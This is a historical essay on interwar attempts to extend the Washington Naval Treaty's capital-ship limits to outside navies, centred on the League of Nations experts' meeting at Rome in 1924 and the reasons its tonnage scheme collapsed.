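# Attempts to extend the interwar naval limits to navies outside the treaties, 1924–1937

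## What did the Washington Treaty limit, and which navies did it leave out?

The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 limited the battle fleets of its only parties, the British Empire, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It came into force in August 1923 and lapsed at the end of 1936. Apart from those of Germany and a few other states limited by their peace treaties, the navies of the rest of the world (the outside navies, or outsiders) could build whatever their governments wanted and could afford. Attempts to limit the outside navies went on for fifteen years. The League of Nations gathered naval experts at Rome in February 1924, but no treaty followed. In July 1937 Britain signed agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union that limited the size and guns of ships but not their number.

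### Five quotas and one ceiling

The treaty began as an American plan. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, a US State Department edition of part of the Versailles Treaty with historical notes, the world war had left the powers with more ships than peace required, and the United States was keen to cut the cost. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, presented a detailed scheme at the conference's first public meeting, and its main features were kept through the negotiations. New Zealand's delegate, Sir John Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, counted nine powers at Washington but only five in the naval talks. The other four, Belgium, China, Portugal and the Netherlands, came to discuss the Pacific and the Far East, so the Dutch navy remained outside the treaty.

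The limits fell mainly on capital ships, a term that usually means battleships and battlecruisers (a battlecruiser has a battleship's guns but thinner armour and more speed). HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) defines a future capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. A coastal vessel of 4,000 tons with a single 9-inch gun would therefore count as a capital ship, which matters for the small navies of northern Europe.

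Tons here measure standard displacement, the weight of a ship complete and ready for sea, with crew, ammunition, provisions and stores on board, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). Displacement is the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. Each ton is 2,240 pounds.

The treaty limited capital ships in two ways, and the difference between them matters for much of the later history. A quantitative limit caps a navy's total tonnage or number of ships, while a qualitative limit caps the displacement and gun calibre of each ship. Article IV set the quantitative limit by giving each power its own quota of total capital-ship tonnage. Articles V and VI set the qualitative limit for all five powers at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

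| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Capital-ship quota (tons) | Aircraft-carrier total (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The quotas were in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. (The Office of the Historian gives the last two as 1.75, slightly more than the tonnages work out to.) They set the size each fleet would have at the end of a long replacement programme, which the treaty's tables scheduled to 1942. In the meantime, each power kept a list of named ships and got rid of the rest. By Salmond's count, the United States gave up thirty ships, including fifteen still under construction on which it had already spent 332 million dollars.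 Britain gave up twenty and Japan eighteen; France and Italy gave up none. Britain could build two new ships and the United States could finish two, but otherwise no power could lay down a capital ship until 1931, or 1927 for France and Italy. France and Italy could also divide their quotas into a few large ships or more small ones, as long as no ship exceeded the ceiling.

The treaty limited smaller warships less strictly. It capped each navy's total aircraft carrier tonnage and the size of each carrier, normally at 27,000 tons. The five governments agreed on a maximum size for cruisers but not on how many each navy needed. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could have as many as it wanted. Destroyers and submarines had no limit of their own in size or number. After failing to get submarines abolished, the British refused any cap on the number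 of ships used to hunt them. Salmond reports their reason, which was that they had needed some 3,000 vessels against German submarines, of which on average nine or ten were operating around Britain at any one time.

### The navies outside

The Office of the Historian estimates that the Washington Treaty and its London successor of 1930 controlled the ratios among roughly nine-tenths of the world's naval armament. TIME's report on the 1924 Rome meeting named ten outside navies whose positions the delegates discussed: those of Russia, Chile, Brazil, Argentina, Spain, Norway, Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and Greece. Adding Turkey, which sent nobody to Rome, brings the count to eleven. In the table, a dreadnought is a battleship of the type introduced by HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, with a main battery of heavy guns all of one calibre.

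| Outside navy | Principal capital ships, about 1922 |
|---|---|
| Soviet Russia | Four dreadnoughts in the Baltic, one of them burnt out |
| Spain | Three small dreadnoughts of about 15,000 tons each |
| Argentina | Two dreadnoughts from American yards |
| Brazil | Two dreadnoughts from British yards |
| Chile | One dreadnought from a British yard |
| Greece | Two older battleships, bought from the United States in 1914 |
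| Turkey | One battlecruiser, formerly the German *Goeben* |
| Sweden | Armoured coast-defence ships, the newest three with 11-inch guns |
| Norway | Small armoured coast-defence ships |
| Denmark | Small armoured coast-defence ships |
| Netherlands | Small armoured coast-defence ships |

The northern navies had no battleships in the usual sense, but they appear in lists of capital-ship tonnage because the definition also covered ships with guns above 8 inches. The Auckland Star's *Conference on Naval Strength* (1924) gives Sweden's existing tonnage as 60,000, while *Experts Have Tentative Plan*, a press report on a League draft that took existing fleets as its basis, gives Brazil's as about 45,000. By this measure Sweden was stronger, although each Brazilian dreadnought was more than twice the size of any Swedish ship. Total tonnage was a crude measure of what a fleet could do, but any extension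 of the quotas would have to use it.

Germany belongs in a different class. It had no part in the Washington Treaty because the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 had already limited its navy, and much more severely. Article 181 allowed it six battleships of an old type, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats in commission, and no submarines at all. Article 183 held the whole navy to 15,000 men, of whom no more than 1,500 could be officers and warrant officers. Under Article 190 Germany could build only replacements, after twenty years for a battleship or cruiser and fifteen for a destroyer, and the replacements had ceilings of their own:

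| Type of replacement | Maximum displacement (tons) |
|---|---|
| Armoured ship | 10,000 |
| Light cruiser | 6,000 |
| Destroyer | 800 |
| Torpedo boat | 200 |

Versailles thus limited both the number of German warships and the displacement of each, on terms dictated by the victors. The displacement limit still left room to increase a ship's fighting power. When Germany replaced its old battleships, its designers saved weight with welded hulls and other devices. The Office of the Historian describes the new ships as nominally 10,000 tons, with striking power comparable to a battleship's. The press called them pocket battleships.

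### Why weak navies mattered to strong ones

None of the eleven outsiders could have fought the British or American fleet, but an outsider could more easily have approached the strength of France or Italy, the two smallest signatories. Each had a quota of 175,000 tons, or five ships of the maximum size. Three such ships would have given an outsider 105,000 tons, which was three-fifths of either quota and the amount Spain requested at Rome. Soviet Russia requested 490,000 tons there, nearly three times the French quota and more than one and a half times the Japanese one.

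A signatory in that position could not exceed its own quota in reply. The treaty had no escalator clause, which would have let a party exceed a limit, after notice, when another power had exceeded it (the London Treaty of 1936 did have one). Under Article XXI, a party that believed "any change of circumstances" had materially affected its security at sea could call the other four into conference to reconsider the terms. They had to attend, but any amendment needed the consent of all five.

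If the five parties could not agree, Article XXIII let any one of them end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, to take effect at the end of 1936 at the earliest. (Article XXII also let a party at war suspend most of its obligations while the fighting lasted.) A local worry could therefore affect all five. A French government alarmed by a neighbour outside the treaty might ask for more tonnage, Italy would want the same, and a refusal could eventually release Japan and the United States from limits that had nothing to do with the Mediterranean.

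That chain follows from the articles, but the treaty names no outside rival, and its wording doesn't show which of them, if any, the negotiators feared. In *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, the historian Christopher Hall (1982) concludes that the system's breakdown showed the weakness of arms limits that are "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". He is judging the whole system, though, and the threats he names are Japan and Germany. Japan was in the treaty from the start, so the case for worrying about the smaller outsiders must rest on what they might have built.

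### Rules that bound outsiders indirectly

The five signatories could not set limits for other states, but four articles of the treaty controlled the signatories' own shipyards and surplus ships.

Article XV barred yards in a signatory's territory from building a warship for a non-signatory that exceeded the treaty's displacement and gun limits for its type. Chile, for example, could order a battleship in Britain, but not one of 40,000 tons. The rule for aircraft carriers was slightly stricter than the one the signatories set themselves. Each signatory could have two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but a carrier built for export could not exceed 27,000.

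This extended the qualitative ceiling well beyond the five signatories. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Greece and Turkey had all got their big ships from abroad, and the leading builders were now bound by the treaty. German yards could not supply larger ships either. The League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923) states that Article 170 of the Versailles Treaty prohibited Germany from making war material of any kind for foreign countries. The quotas, however, did not restrict outsiders. A country outside the treaty could order as many 35,000-ton ships as it had money for, and one with capable yards at home could ignore the ceiling too.

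Article XVI also required any signatory whose shipyards took on a warship for a non-signatory to promptly tell the other four signatories the date of the contract and the date the keel was laid. It had to report the ship's standard displacement and main dimensions, both as planned and on completion, but not its guns or armour. The customer therefore lost some secrecy even though it had not agreed to the treaty.

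Article XVII barred a signatory at war from taking over a warship that was being built in its territory for another state, or one that was finished but not yet delivered. This rule benefited states outside the treaty. In August 1914 Britain had seized two battleships that its yards were building for Turkey, and both appear, as *Agincourt* and *Erin*, in the treaty's list of British ships to scrap. Britain had also taken over Chile's dreadnought during the war and sold her back in 1920.

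Article XVIII bound each signatory not to hand over any warship, "by gift, sale or any mode of transfer", for use in a foreign navy. With nearly seventy American, British and Japanese capital ships due to leave service, this may have been the most important of the four articles for navies outside the treaty. A single discarded dreadnought would have transformed the Greek navy or doubled the number of dreadnoughts in Chile's, and a ship otherwise due to be scrapped would have sold for a low price. The rule left a gap of eighteen months between signature and ratification. The conference evidently saw the danger, since the documents that the Naval War College (1921) collected include a separate resolution on the sale of ships before the treaty was ratified.

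### No article for new members

The Washington Treaty gave other states no way to join. None of the twenty-four articles in the HM Stationery Office text allows another state to accede, and Article XXIV provides for ratification only by the five "Contracting Powers". The omission was probably deliberate. A resolution of the same conference on foreign courts in China let other interested powers accede within three months by written notice to the American government. The treaty on submarines and poison gas, which the five powers signed on the same day as the naval treaty, was also open to other states, and the League of Nations Assembly wanted its members and other states to adhere to it.

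The quotas are probably part of the explanation. A ban on poison gas, or a ceiling of 35,000 tons per ship, is the same for everyone, so a state can accept it just by signing. A quota has to be set for each state, and Article IV set quotas for only five powers. Adding a sixth would have required an amendment that all five approved.

At a Pan-American conference in Santiago in 1923, the American republics recommended that governments adhere to the Washington Treaty's limits of 35,000 tons for capital ships, 27,000 tons for aircraft carriers and 16 inches for guns. They left out the treaty's quotas, which were much harder to accept. This was only a recommendation, and following it would not have required South American states to give up anything they had, since none then had a ship anywhere near 35,000 tons.

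In September 1922 the League of Nations Assembly recommended a conference of all states, including non-members, to consider extending "the principles of the Washington Treaty" to those that had not signed it. The League's military advisers had already drafted a separate convention for this purpose, with a tonnage quota for each navy outside the treaty.

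## What did the League of Nations propose at Rome in 1924, and what did the outside navies ask for?

The draft convention came from the Permanent Advisory Commission, a body of army, navy and air officers appointed by their governments to advise the League's Council. The Council was the League's executive and had ten members by 1924, with permanent seats for Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The commission's Naval Sub-Commission dealt with ships. A Temporary Mixed Commission, made up mostly of civilians (politicians, economists, trade unionists and employers), worked alongside the officers and considered disarmament more broadly.

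The Assembly, where every member state had a seat, took up the officers' draft in September 1922. According to the League of Nations report of August 1923, the Assembly asked the Council to call its conference of all states as soon as possible. Meanwhile, every government was to receive the draft, the reports of both commissions and the text of the Washington Treaty. The Assembly also wanted the conference to give due consideration to special cases, "including those of the new States". Because the draft started from existing fleets, it would have given new states such as Poland and Finland, which had no capital ships, a quota of zero.

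### The Council hesitates

The Council met in Paris in January and February 1923 and agreed to call the conference, but delayed it because some of the five powers had not yet ratified the Washington Treaty and a Pan-American conference was about to open in Santiago, with arms among its subjects. The League's conference would meet in Geneva after the Santiago conference ended.

The Council also put off deciding whether to invite states that did not belong to the League. Only two of the outside navies with capital ships belonged to non-members, those of Soviet Russia and Turkey. Sweden faced the Soviet fleet across the Baltic, and Greece had just fought a war with Turkey, so neither could easily accept a limit that did not apply to its neighbour. In February the Temporary Mixed Commission asked the Council to consider having the officers extend their technical scheme to non-members. The Council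 postponed the question in April and again in July.

By January 1924 the League had changed its mind. Its *Monthly Summary* for that month (League of Nations, 1924) announced that the Naval Sub-Commission would meet in Rome on 14 February to consider applying the Washington principles to states that had not signed, "whether or not Members of the League". The Washington Treaty was now in force, which removed one cause of delay. The Rome meeting was for experts to prepare for the conference that the Assembly had asked for.

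### Santiago and other separate routes

While the Council waited, the American republics discussed arms limits at Santiago. They endorsed the Washington ceilings on individual ships but were much vaguer about total strength. They recommended only that governments prepare treaties for "the judicious regulation of their respective armaments". Each government was to do so within its "free and absolute sovereignty", consulting whichever states it chose, on whatever conditions it thought appropriate.

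Argentina, Brazil and Chile had reason to avoid fixing totals. They had bought their dreadnoughts with one another's navies in mind, so any total for one would have to be acceptable to the other two.

In June 1923 Villegas, the Chilean minister in Rome and a member of the Temporary Mixed Commission, told his colleagues on the commission that the Santiago resolutions agreed with their work and with the spirit of the League's Covenant. This was broadly true, since the conference had condemned the "armed peace" and favoured conciliation of disputes, but the resolutions fell well short of the League's draft on total naval strength.

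Five Central American states had signed a convention in Washington on 7 February 1923 to limit their armaments. Urrutia, the Colombian member of the Temporary Mixed Commission, called it the first of its kind. None of the five owned a capital ship, so the convention did not help solve the naval problem.

Soviet Russia had also tried a regional approach. In December 1922 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland sent delegates to a conference in Moscow, where Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet delegate and the conference's president, proposed a scheme for limiting armaments. Poland, speaking also for Estonia, Finland and Latvia, presented a draft agreement on non-aggression. The conference discussed both and ended after ten days without definite decisions. Prince Radziwill, one of the Polish delegates, gave the League this account, so the Soviet side might have told it differently. Still, the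 Soviet government was evidently willing to discuss limits before the League invited it to Rome.

### Washington stays away

The United States approved of the idea but would not take part. The Auckland Star's *The Navy Ratio* (1924), a cable sent from Washington on 2 January, gives two reasons. Attending would imply recognition of the League, which the United States had refused to join, and Russia, whose Soviet government it did not recognise, would be there. The cable names no official and places the coming conference in London rather than Rome, so it is not fully reliable, but both reasons fit American policy at the time.

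The American objection to the League was less firm than it sounds. On 4 February, ten days before the Rome meeting opened, Joseph Grew, the American minister in Berne, attended the League's Temporary Mixed Commission in Geneva as the first representative the United States had sent there. He came to discuss the arms trade, because the Americans disliked an existing convention on the subject and the League wanted to write one they could sign. He had no authority to bind his government. Washington could evidently work with a League body when it had something to gain, but it had less to gain from naval talks because its own quota was already settled.

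The League could legally proceed without the United States because it was preparing a separate convention, not an amendment to the Washington Treaty. But the American absence meant that one of the two largest naval powers would have no say in the figures.

### Who came to Rome

The meeting ran from 14 to 25 February. The League listed seventeen states as present, one more than TIME counted. Ten belonged to the Naval Sub-Commission because they sat on the Council. The League had invited the other seven because they owned capital ships.

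| Position | States represented at Rome |
|---|---|
| Washington signatories | Britain, France, Italy, Japan |
| Outside navies on the Sub-Commission | Brazil, Spain, Sweden |
| Outside navies invited for the meeting | Argentina, Chile, Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Soviet Russia |
| Council members without capital ships | Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Uruguay |

Some accounts give a different list of attendees. The Auckland Star's London correspondent wrote that Argentina had no official representative. *Soviet Union wanted to have larger tonnage for building battleships* (2016), a warshipsresearch blog post relaying a Dutch newspaper item from the time, includes Turkey.

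The League's records show that Argentina attended and Turkey did not. Argentina had agreed by January to send a delegate, and the list of those present names Captain Jorge Games. Turkey is on neither the January list nor the February one, and the Auckland Star's correspondent also noted its absence. The blog's list is unreliable in other ways, since it omits Spain, whose demands were among the best reported of the meeting. The correspondent may have heard that Captain Games could not commit his government and taken this to mean that Argentina had sent nobody.

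Most delegates were admirals or naval captains, but Belgium sent a lieutenant-general, and Czechoslovakia and Uruguay each sent a major. The Soviet delegate, Eugene Behrens (Berens in the League's spelling), drew the most notice. He was naval attaché to the Soviet Union's military council, and TIME described him as a typical aristocrat of the Tsar's time who spoke fluent French and showed great interest in the League.

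### What the meeting could decide

The Rome meeting could decide very little. The League called the work "merely preliminary and technical" and left politics to the Council and the later conference, where delegates would have power to sign. A naval officer at Rome could give the figure he thought his country's security required, but it did not bind his government. The tonnages that newspapers described as "allotted" to navies were figures that the experts were ready to send to Geneva.

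The officers from the outside navies began by stating, in turn, the tonnage each considered compatible, on technical grounds, with his country's security. Each also gave his opinion on a naval holiday, a period of years in which nobody would start a new capital ship. The Washington powers had accepted one for themselves.

After a general discussion, the meeting handed the drafting to a committee of five. The Dutch member represented northern Europe, the Brazilian South America, the Spaniard the Mediterranean, and the French and Italian members the Washington signatories. They based their report on the Sub-Commission's earlier project and included a summary of the delegates' opinions. The committee had no Soviet, British or Japanese member, although Britain and Japan had the largest fleets of the countries at the meeting. France and Italy, the two signatories on the committee, were the ones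 whose quotas an outsider might most easily approach.

The meeting was held in private. On 13 March a member of parliament, Lieutenant-Commander Kenworthy, asked the British government what the result had been. Ammon, answering for the government, confirmed that the meeting had ended and that Rear-Admiral Aubrey Smith had represented Britain, but declined to say what the report contained until the Council had published or considered it (Hansard, 1924).

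The League's *Monthly Summary* prints no tonnages, so the figures come from the press. The fullest set is in the *Auckland Star*, whose correspondent wrote from London on 23 February, two days before the meeting closed. He relied on other newspapers, which he said were usually well informed and "fairly agreed" with one another. His figures are good evidence of what people outside the meeting believed, but weaker evidence of what the final report contained.

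### The status quo rule gives way

The meeting started from the status quo rule, which would limit each outside navy to the capital-ship tonnage it already had. The Auckland Star's correspondent traced the rule to a League meeting in Geneva the year before.

The officers probably liked the rule because it spared them from judging how large a navy Norway needed, or comparing the coast of Chile with that of Greece. Battleships were hard to hide, and their tonnage was generally published. The American plan at Washington had also started from existing fleets. But the rule would have frozen a ranking that had come about by accident. Sweden would have kept a third more capital-ship tonnage than Brazil, because it had been building armoured coast-defence ships for a generation. A state whose fleet had decayed through war or poverty would have been held to its reduced strength.

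The procedure also worked against the rule, because it invited each delegate to name the tonnage his country's security required, and few naval officers would name only the tonnage they already had. Sweden accepted its existing 60,000 tons, but Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands asked for more and got it.

The following table compares each navy's existing tonnage with what it reportedly asked for and was allotted. The last column shows how many ships of 35,000 tons, the Washington Treaty maximum, would fit in the allotment. Spain's existing tonnage is an estimate from its three dreadnoughts of about 15,000 tons each.

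| Outside navy | Held (tons or ships) | Asked for (tons) | Allotted, by press reports (tons) | 35,000-ton ships in the allotment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1 |
| Netherlands | Coast-defence ships | An increase | 26,000 | 0 |
| Denmark | Coast-defence ships | An increase | 18,000 | 0 |
| Norway | Coast-defence ships | An increase | 16,000 | 0 |
| Spain | About 45,000 | 105,000 | 80,000 or 83,000 | 2 |
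| Brazil | About 45,000 | Not reported | 80,000 | 2 |
| Chile | One dreadnought | Not reported | 80,000 | 2 |
| Argentina | Two dreadnoughts | Not reported | 80,000, if it agreed | 2 |
| Greece | Two older battleships | Equality with Turkey | Equality with Turkey | Not fixed |
| Turkey | One battlecruiser | Absent | None reported | Not fixed |
| Soviet Russia | Four dreadnoughts, one burnt out | 400,000 or 490,000 | None | None |

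The northern increases were small. The Dutch, Danish and Norwegian allotments together came to 60,000 tons, the same as Sweden's alone, and none of the three was large enough for even one battleship of the maximum Washington size. These navies could have replaced and perhaps improved their coast-defence ships, but not built a different kind of fleet.

The South American allotments were generous. Brazil's 80,000 tons was nearly 80 per cent more than the 45,000 it had, whereas the Washington quotas of Japan and the United States exceeded the tonnage they kept in 1922 by about 5 per cent. The basis for the 80,000 tons is not reported. It may have been the sum of Brazil's existing tonnage and one new 35,000-ton ship, with Chile and Argentina given the same figure for parity.

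The building plans that the Auckland Star's correspondent heard about partly fit this. Brazil and Chile were to start building 35,000 tons in three years' time and scrap some of their old ships. That would have been 1927, when the Washington Treaty let France and Italy start replacing theirs, so the three years may have been the naval holiday. But if the old ships were to be scrapped, the new one would not simply have been added to them, and the origin of the 80,000 remains a guess.

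Greece asked for equality with Turkey and got it, but this was hardly a limit. It would restrain Greece only if something restrained Turkey, which was neither at the meeting nor in the League. If Turkey had bought two battleships, Greece could have claimed two under the same clause.

The eight numerical allotments total 440,000 tons, compared with 350,000 for France and Italy combined. The correspondent concluded that the meeting had produced a demand for more naval building instead of disarmament, and he thought that naval experts could hardly have been expected to favor reduction. He still hoped that the League would scale the figures down at Geneva through mutual concessions. He had a point about the demand for building, but a quota only permits a state to build ships, and without a convention the eight states had no limit.

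### Spain withdraws

Spain was already involved in the League's disarmament work. It had a seat on the Council, and a Spanish admiral, the Marquis de Magaz, served on the Permanent Advisory Commission and the Temporary Mixed Commission, for which he had written a draft convention on the arms trade that month. He and Captain Montagut represented Spain at Rome, and the Spanish member sat on the drafting committee.

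Spain asked for 105,000 tons, or three full-size ships. That would have let it replace its three small dreadnoughts one for one with ships as large as any in the French or Italian navy. This may have been its argument, but the press reports don't give one.

The experts would not agree and, by the Auckland Star's account, settled on 80,000 tons, enough for two full-sized ships with 10,000 tons left over. Spain could instead have had three ships of about 26,700 tons each, much larger than its existing ones but well short of the strongest that its Mediterranean neighbours could build. The allotment also put Spain level with three South American countries that were former colonies of Spain or its neighbours, which led the correspondent to exclaim about the shade of Cortés.

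The Spanish delegate then withdrew. *Naval Conference* (1924), a Reuter cable of 27 February printed in the Hawera & Normanby Star, reported that he had published a frank statement of his reasons, despite a semi-official denial of any dissension. He had failed to win general support for 105,000 tons instead of the 83,000 permitted.

The cable's figure of 83,000 tons is probably better, since it comes from the delegate's own statement after the meeting, while the 80,000 comes from a letter written before the meeting ended. The 3,000-ton difference hardly matters, because it would not have allowed Spain a third full-size battleship, and even 83,000 tons was 22,000 short of what Spain wanted.

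The League recorded that the experts had unanimously approved the report for transmission to the Council, and it did not mention a withdrawal. Reuter found the claim of unanimity hard to reconcile with the news of quarrels. Both accounts could be true, because the drafting committee's task was to summarise the members' opinions, and a delegate can approve an accurate summary of a disagreement without giving up his side of it. The vote may also have been unanimous because the Spanish delegate had already left. The declaration of unanimity is therefore poor evidence that the outside navies accepted their figures.

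### The Soviet demand

Soviet Russia asked for far more than anyone else, but newspapers disagreed about how much. The Auckland Star's correspondent gave 490,000 tons. Reuter gave 400,000, as did a Dutch newspaper item relayed by warshipsresearch and datelined Nauen, the site of a German wireless station. News agencies passed cables to one another, so the two reports of 400,000 may have a common origin, and without an official figure their agreement doesn't settle the question.

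The choice makes less difference than one might expect:

| Figure reported | Ships of 35,000 tons | Share of the British quota |
|---|---|---|
| 490,000 tons | 14 exactly | 93 per cent |
| 400,000 tons | 11, with 15,000 tons over | 76 per cent |
| 110,000 tons (reported counter-proposal) | 3, with 5,000 tons over | 21 per cent |

Even the lower demand would have put the Soviet navy ahead of Japan's on paper.

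According to the Auckland Star's correspondent, Behrens argued that Russia faced four seas and wished to maintain four fleets. The seas were presumably the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Arctic and the Pacific, and a ship in one could not quickly help in another. The Russian Baltic Fleet had spent more than seven months sailing to the Pacific in 1904 and 1905, and the Japanese destroyed it at Tsushima when it arrived. TIME quoted Behrens as telling the meeting that a limit was "all right" for the United States, England and Japan, evidently implying that Russia's position was different.

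This was a serious objection to the whole method. A quota counts tons as if they were interchangeable, which is nearly true for a country with one coast but not for one whose fleet is split among four seas. An even split of 490,000 tons would give each sea 122,500 tons, or three and a half battleships. The Pacific share would have faced a Japanese fleet with a quota of 315,000 tons.

The comparison with Sweden that the correspondent reported was weaker. The Soviets argued that Russia needed such a total to avoid being inferior to Sweden in the Baltic. But four fleets each matching Sweden's 60,000 tons would need only 240,000 tons, about half of what Behrens reportedly asked for.

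The neighbours saw it differently because fleets can move, even if slowly, and it is hard to write a treaty that keeps fourteen battleships in four places. Sweden would have had to consider that it might meet most of them in the Baltic, where they would have outweighed the Swedish fleet about eight to one.

Reuter reported that the Soviets also asked for the Baltic and the Dardanelles to be closed to all warships. Ships must pass through the Dardanelles to get from the Mediterranean to the Black Sea, and the entrance to the Baltic is also narrow. British warships had fought the Bolsheviks in the Baltic as recently as 1919, and Allied squadrons had operated in the Black Sea during the Russian civil war. A convention signed at Lausanne in July 1923 had since confirmed that foreign warships could pass through the Dardanelles in peacetime, within limits on their strength. Taken literally, a closure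 to "all warships" would also have shut the Soviet navy in. Behrens more likely meant the warships of states with no coast on the sea concerned.

If the Soviet government had obtained both closures, it would have had much less need of fourteen battleships, or even eleven. With the British and French kept out of the Baltic, the main fleets left there would have been those of Sweden, Denmark and a Germany restricted by the Treaty of Versailles. In the Black Sea, the only foreign capital ship would have been Turkey's one battlecruiser. This overlap suggests that the closures and the tonnage were partly alternative demands, and that the Soviet government was open to trading one for the other.

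Later accounts often report such a trade, in which the Soviet delegate would have accepted 280,000 tons on certain conditions. That would have allowed eight full-sized ships, a little over half the British quota and somewhat below the Japanese one. The offer is plausible for the reason just given, but unconfirmed. It doesn't appear in the Reuter cable, the Auckland Star's letter, the Dutch item or the League's own summary. Reuter's correspondent, who did report the closures, wrote that Behrens claimed his 400,000 tons "uncompromisingly".

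The experts could not have granted the closures in any case, because the League had confined the meeting to technical questions and access to the Dardanelles was a political one. Turkey, which held the strait, had no delegate at the meeting.

The sources differ on how the other delegates responded to the Soviet tonnage request. According to the Dutch item, the conference wanted to hold the Soviet navy to 110,000 tons, more than any other outsider was offered. The item doesn't explain the figure, which may have been an estimate of the existing fleet under the status quo rule. The Auckland Star's correspondent wrote that the conference would not deal with Russia's naval strength at all. The other delegates may have suggested the lower figure and then left the Soviet navy out after Behrens refused it. On either account, he did not get the quota he had asked for.

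### The report goes to the Council

The Council received the experts' report at its March session. It postponed a detailed examination until its next session, in June, and decided to send copies to all states, both members and non-members, and ask for comments before then if possible. It would then decide whether the experts should meet again and when the full conference should open.

By then, Romania and Portugal had also asked to join any further technical meeting. The League had not invited either to Rome, where the discussion covered only states with capital ships. Romania shared the Black Sea with the Soviet Union, and Portugal's only land neighbour was Spain, so both had reason to care about the two demands the experts had refused. TIME reported that the full conference was expected at Geneva in 1925, but the League had not yet fixed a date.

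## Why did the Rome scheme come to nothing, and did its failure matter?

The League's Council took up the Rome report again in June 1924 and decided not to call a naval conference based on it. The League of Nations Union (1924), a British society that campaigned for the League, reported the decision in its magazine *Headway*. The Council considered the differences "so fundamental that the admirals' deliberations provide no basis for a conference". It sent the whole question back to the Assembly, which would meet in September.

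In March the Council had asked every government for comments, if possible in time for this session. *Headway* mentions no replies, so it is unclear how many arrived, or whether any government offered to take less than its delegate had asked for. According to the magazine, Britain and some other governments opposed a second meeting of the experts because they saw no prospect of a better result. Britain had the most shipping to protect and some reason to want foreign fleets kept small, so its willingness to drop the matter suggests that the navies outside the treaties did not worry it much.

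### The conference that never met

The Council had only a week for the question in June. The Assembly had a month but spent it on a larger question. On 6 September it adopted a resolution from the British and French prime ministers, Ramsay MacDonald and Édouard Herriot, that gave its disarmament committee a new direction. The committee's rapporteur, the Czechoslovak foreign minister Edvard Benes (1924), wrote in *Defining International Aggression* that the arms problem had assumed "a different, a wider and even an unexpected form".

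The new form was the Geneva Protocol, a draft treaty that combined disarmament with compulsory arbitration and mutual help against an aggressor. A general disarmament conference, open to non-members of the League, would meet at Geneva on 15 June 1925. Limiting the outside navies became one item on its agenda. *The June Conference* (Evening Post, 1924), a cable of 27 September, reports that the committee had voted to include naval disarmament in the conference.

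Linking the conference to the protocol made a naval agreement harder to reach. A convention for the outside navies had required agreement on about a dozen tonnage figures. Governments now also had to accept new duties to help one another in war, because the League could cancel or postpone the conference if too few of them had ratified the protocol by 1 May 1925.

In November a Conservative government replaced MacDonald's. In a letter to the League dated 15 November, printed in the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1925), it said it could not yet form an opinion on the protocol or instruct its representative on preparing the conference. In December the Council agreed, at Britain's request, to postpone discussing the protocol until its next session, according to a Reuter cable from Rome, *League of Nations* (1924). Britain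 rejected the protocol in March 1925, and the June conference never met.

Governments therefore never voted on the Rome tonnages. But the Council had given up on them in June 1924, three months before anyone drafted the protocol, so the scheme must have failed for earlier reasons.

### No agreed way to set a quota

*Headway* blamed the method, because most states disliked freezing the existing proportions between fleets.

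Spain had particular reason to object to a strict status quo rule, which could have made a recent loss permanent. One of its three dreadnoughts, *España*, had run aground off Morocco in August 1923 and never sailed again, so by the time of the Rome meeting Spain's usable strength was nearer 30,000 tons than 45,000. The Soviet navy was also well below its former strength after a revolution and a civil war.

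However, the officers at Rome did not insist on the rule, and Spain withdrew even though they had offered it well over twice its usable tonnage. Once they gave up the status quo, the only other basis for limits was what each country needed. A government can justify almost any total on that basis if it may choose which enemies to count, and on how many seas. *Headway* said this approach led to "interminable argument", and the Soviet case supports that.

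The five Washington powers had also started from existing fleets, but they reached agreement because the United States, which could have outbuilt all the others, offered not to. That gave Britain and Japan something valuable in return for their own restraint. No country at Rome could make a comparable offer.

### What could an outsider gain by signing?

By 1924 the five Washington treaty powers had already limited their navies, and other countries benefited from this whether or not they signed anything themselves. Signing would not have reduced the five fleets any further, so an outsider could gain only restraint by other outsiders. That had some value for Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which watched one another's navies, and would have had some for Greece if Turkey had joined. It had much less for Spain, because its Mediterranean neighbours France and Italy would have kept quotas more than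 twice as large as its own.

Hungary's example shows how much a state might concede when it got something in return. It signed an agreement at Geneva during the same Council session that circulated the Rome report. The League of Nations records that Hungary let an outside commissioner-general control the proceeds of a loan and the customs, tobacco, salt and sugar revenues that secured it. If reform lagged, he could intervene in the details of Hungary's spending and taxes. This was much more intrusive than a cap on battleships. In return, Hungary would get a loan of 250 million gold crowns (about £10 million) and a twenty-year ceiling on its treaty payments. Six governments also promised to respect its independence and territory.

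The comparison has limits, since Hungary's currency was collapsing and its government had few alternatives. Sweden and Argentina were in no such trouble, and it is hard to say what would have tempted them. Still, the naval scheme seems to have offered no inducement except the tonnages themselves.

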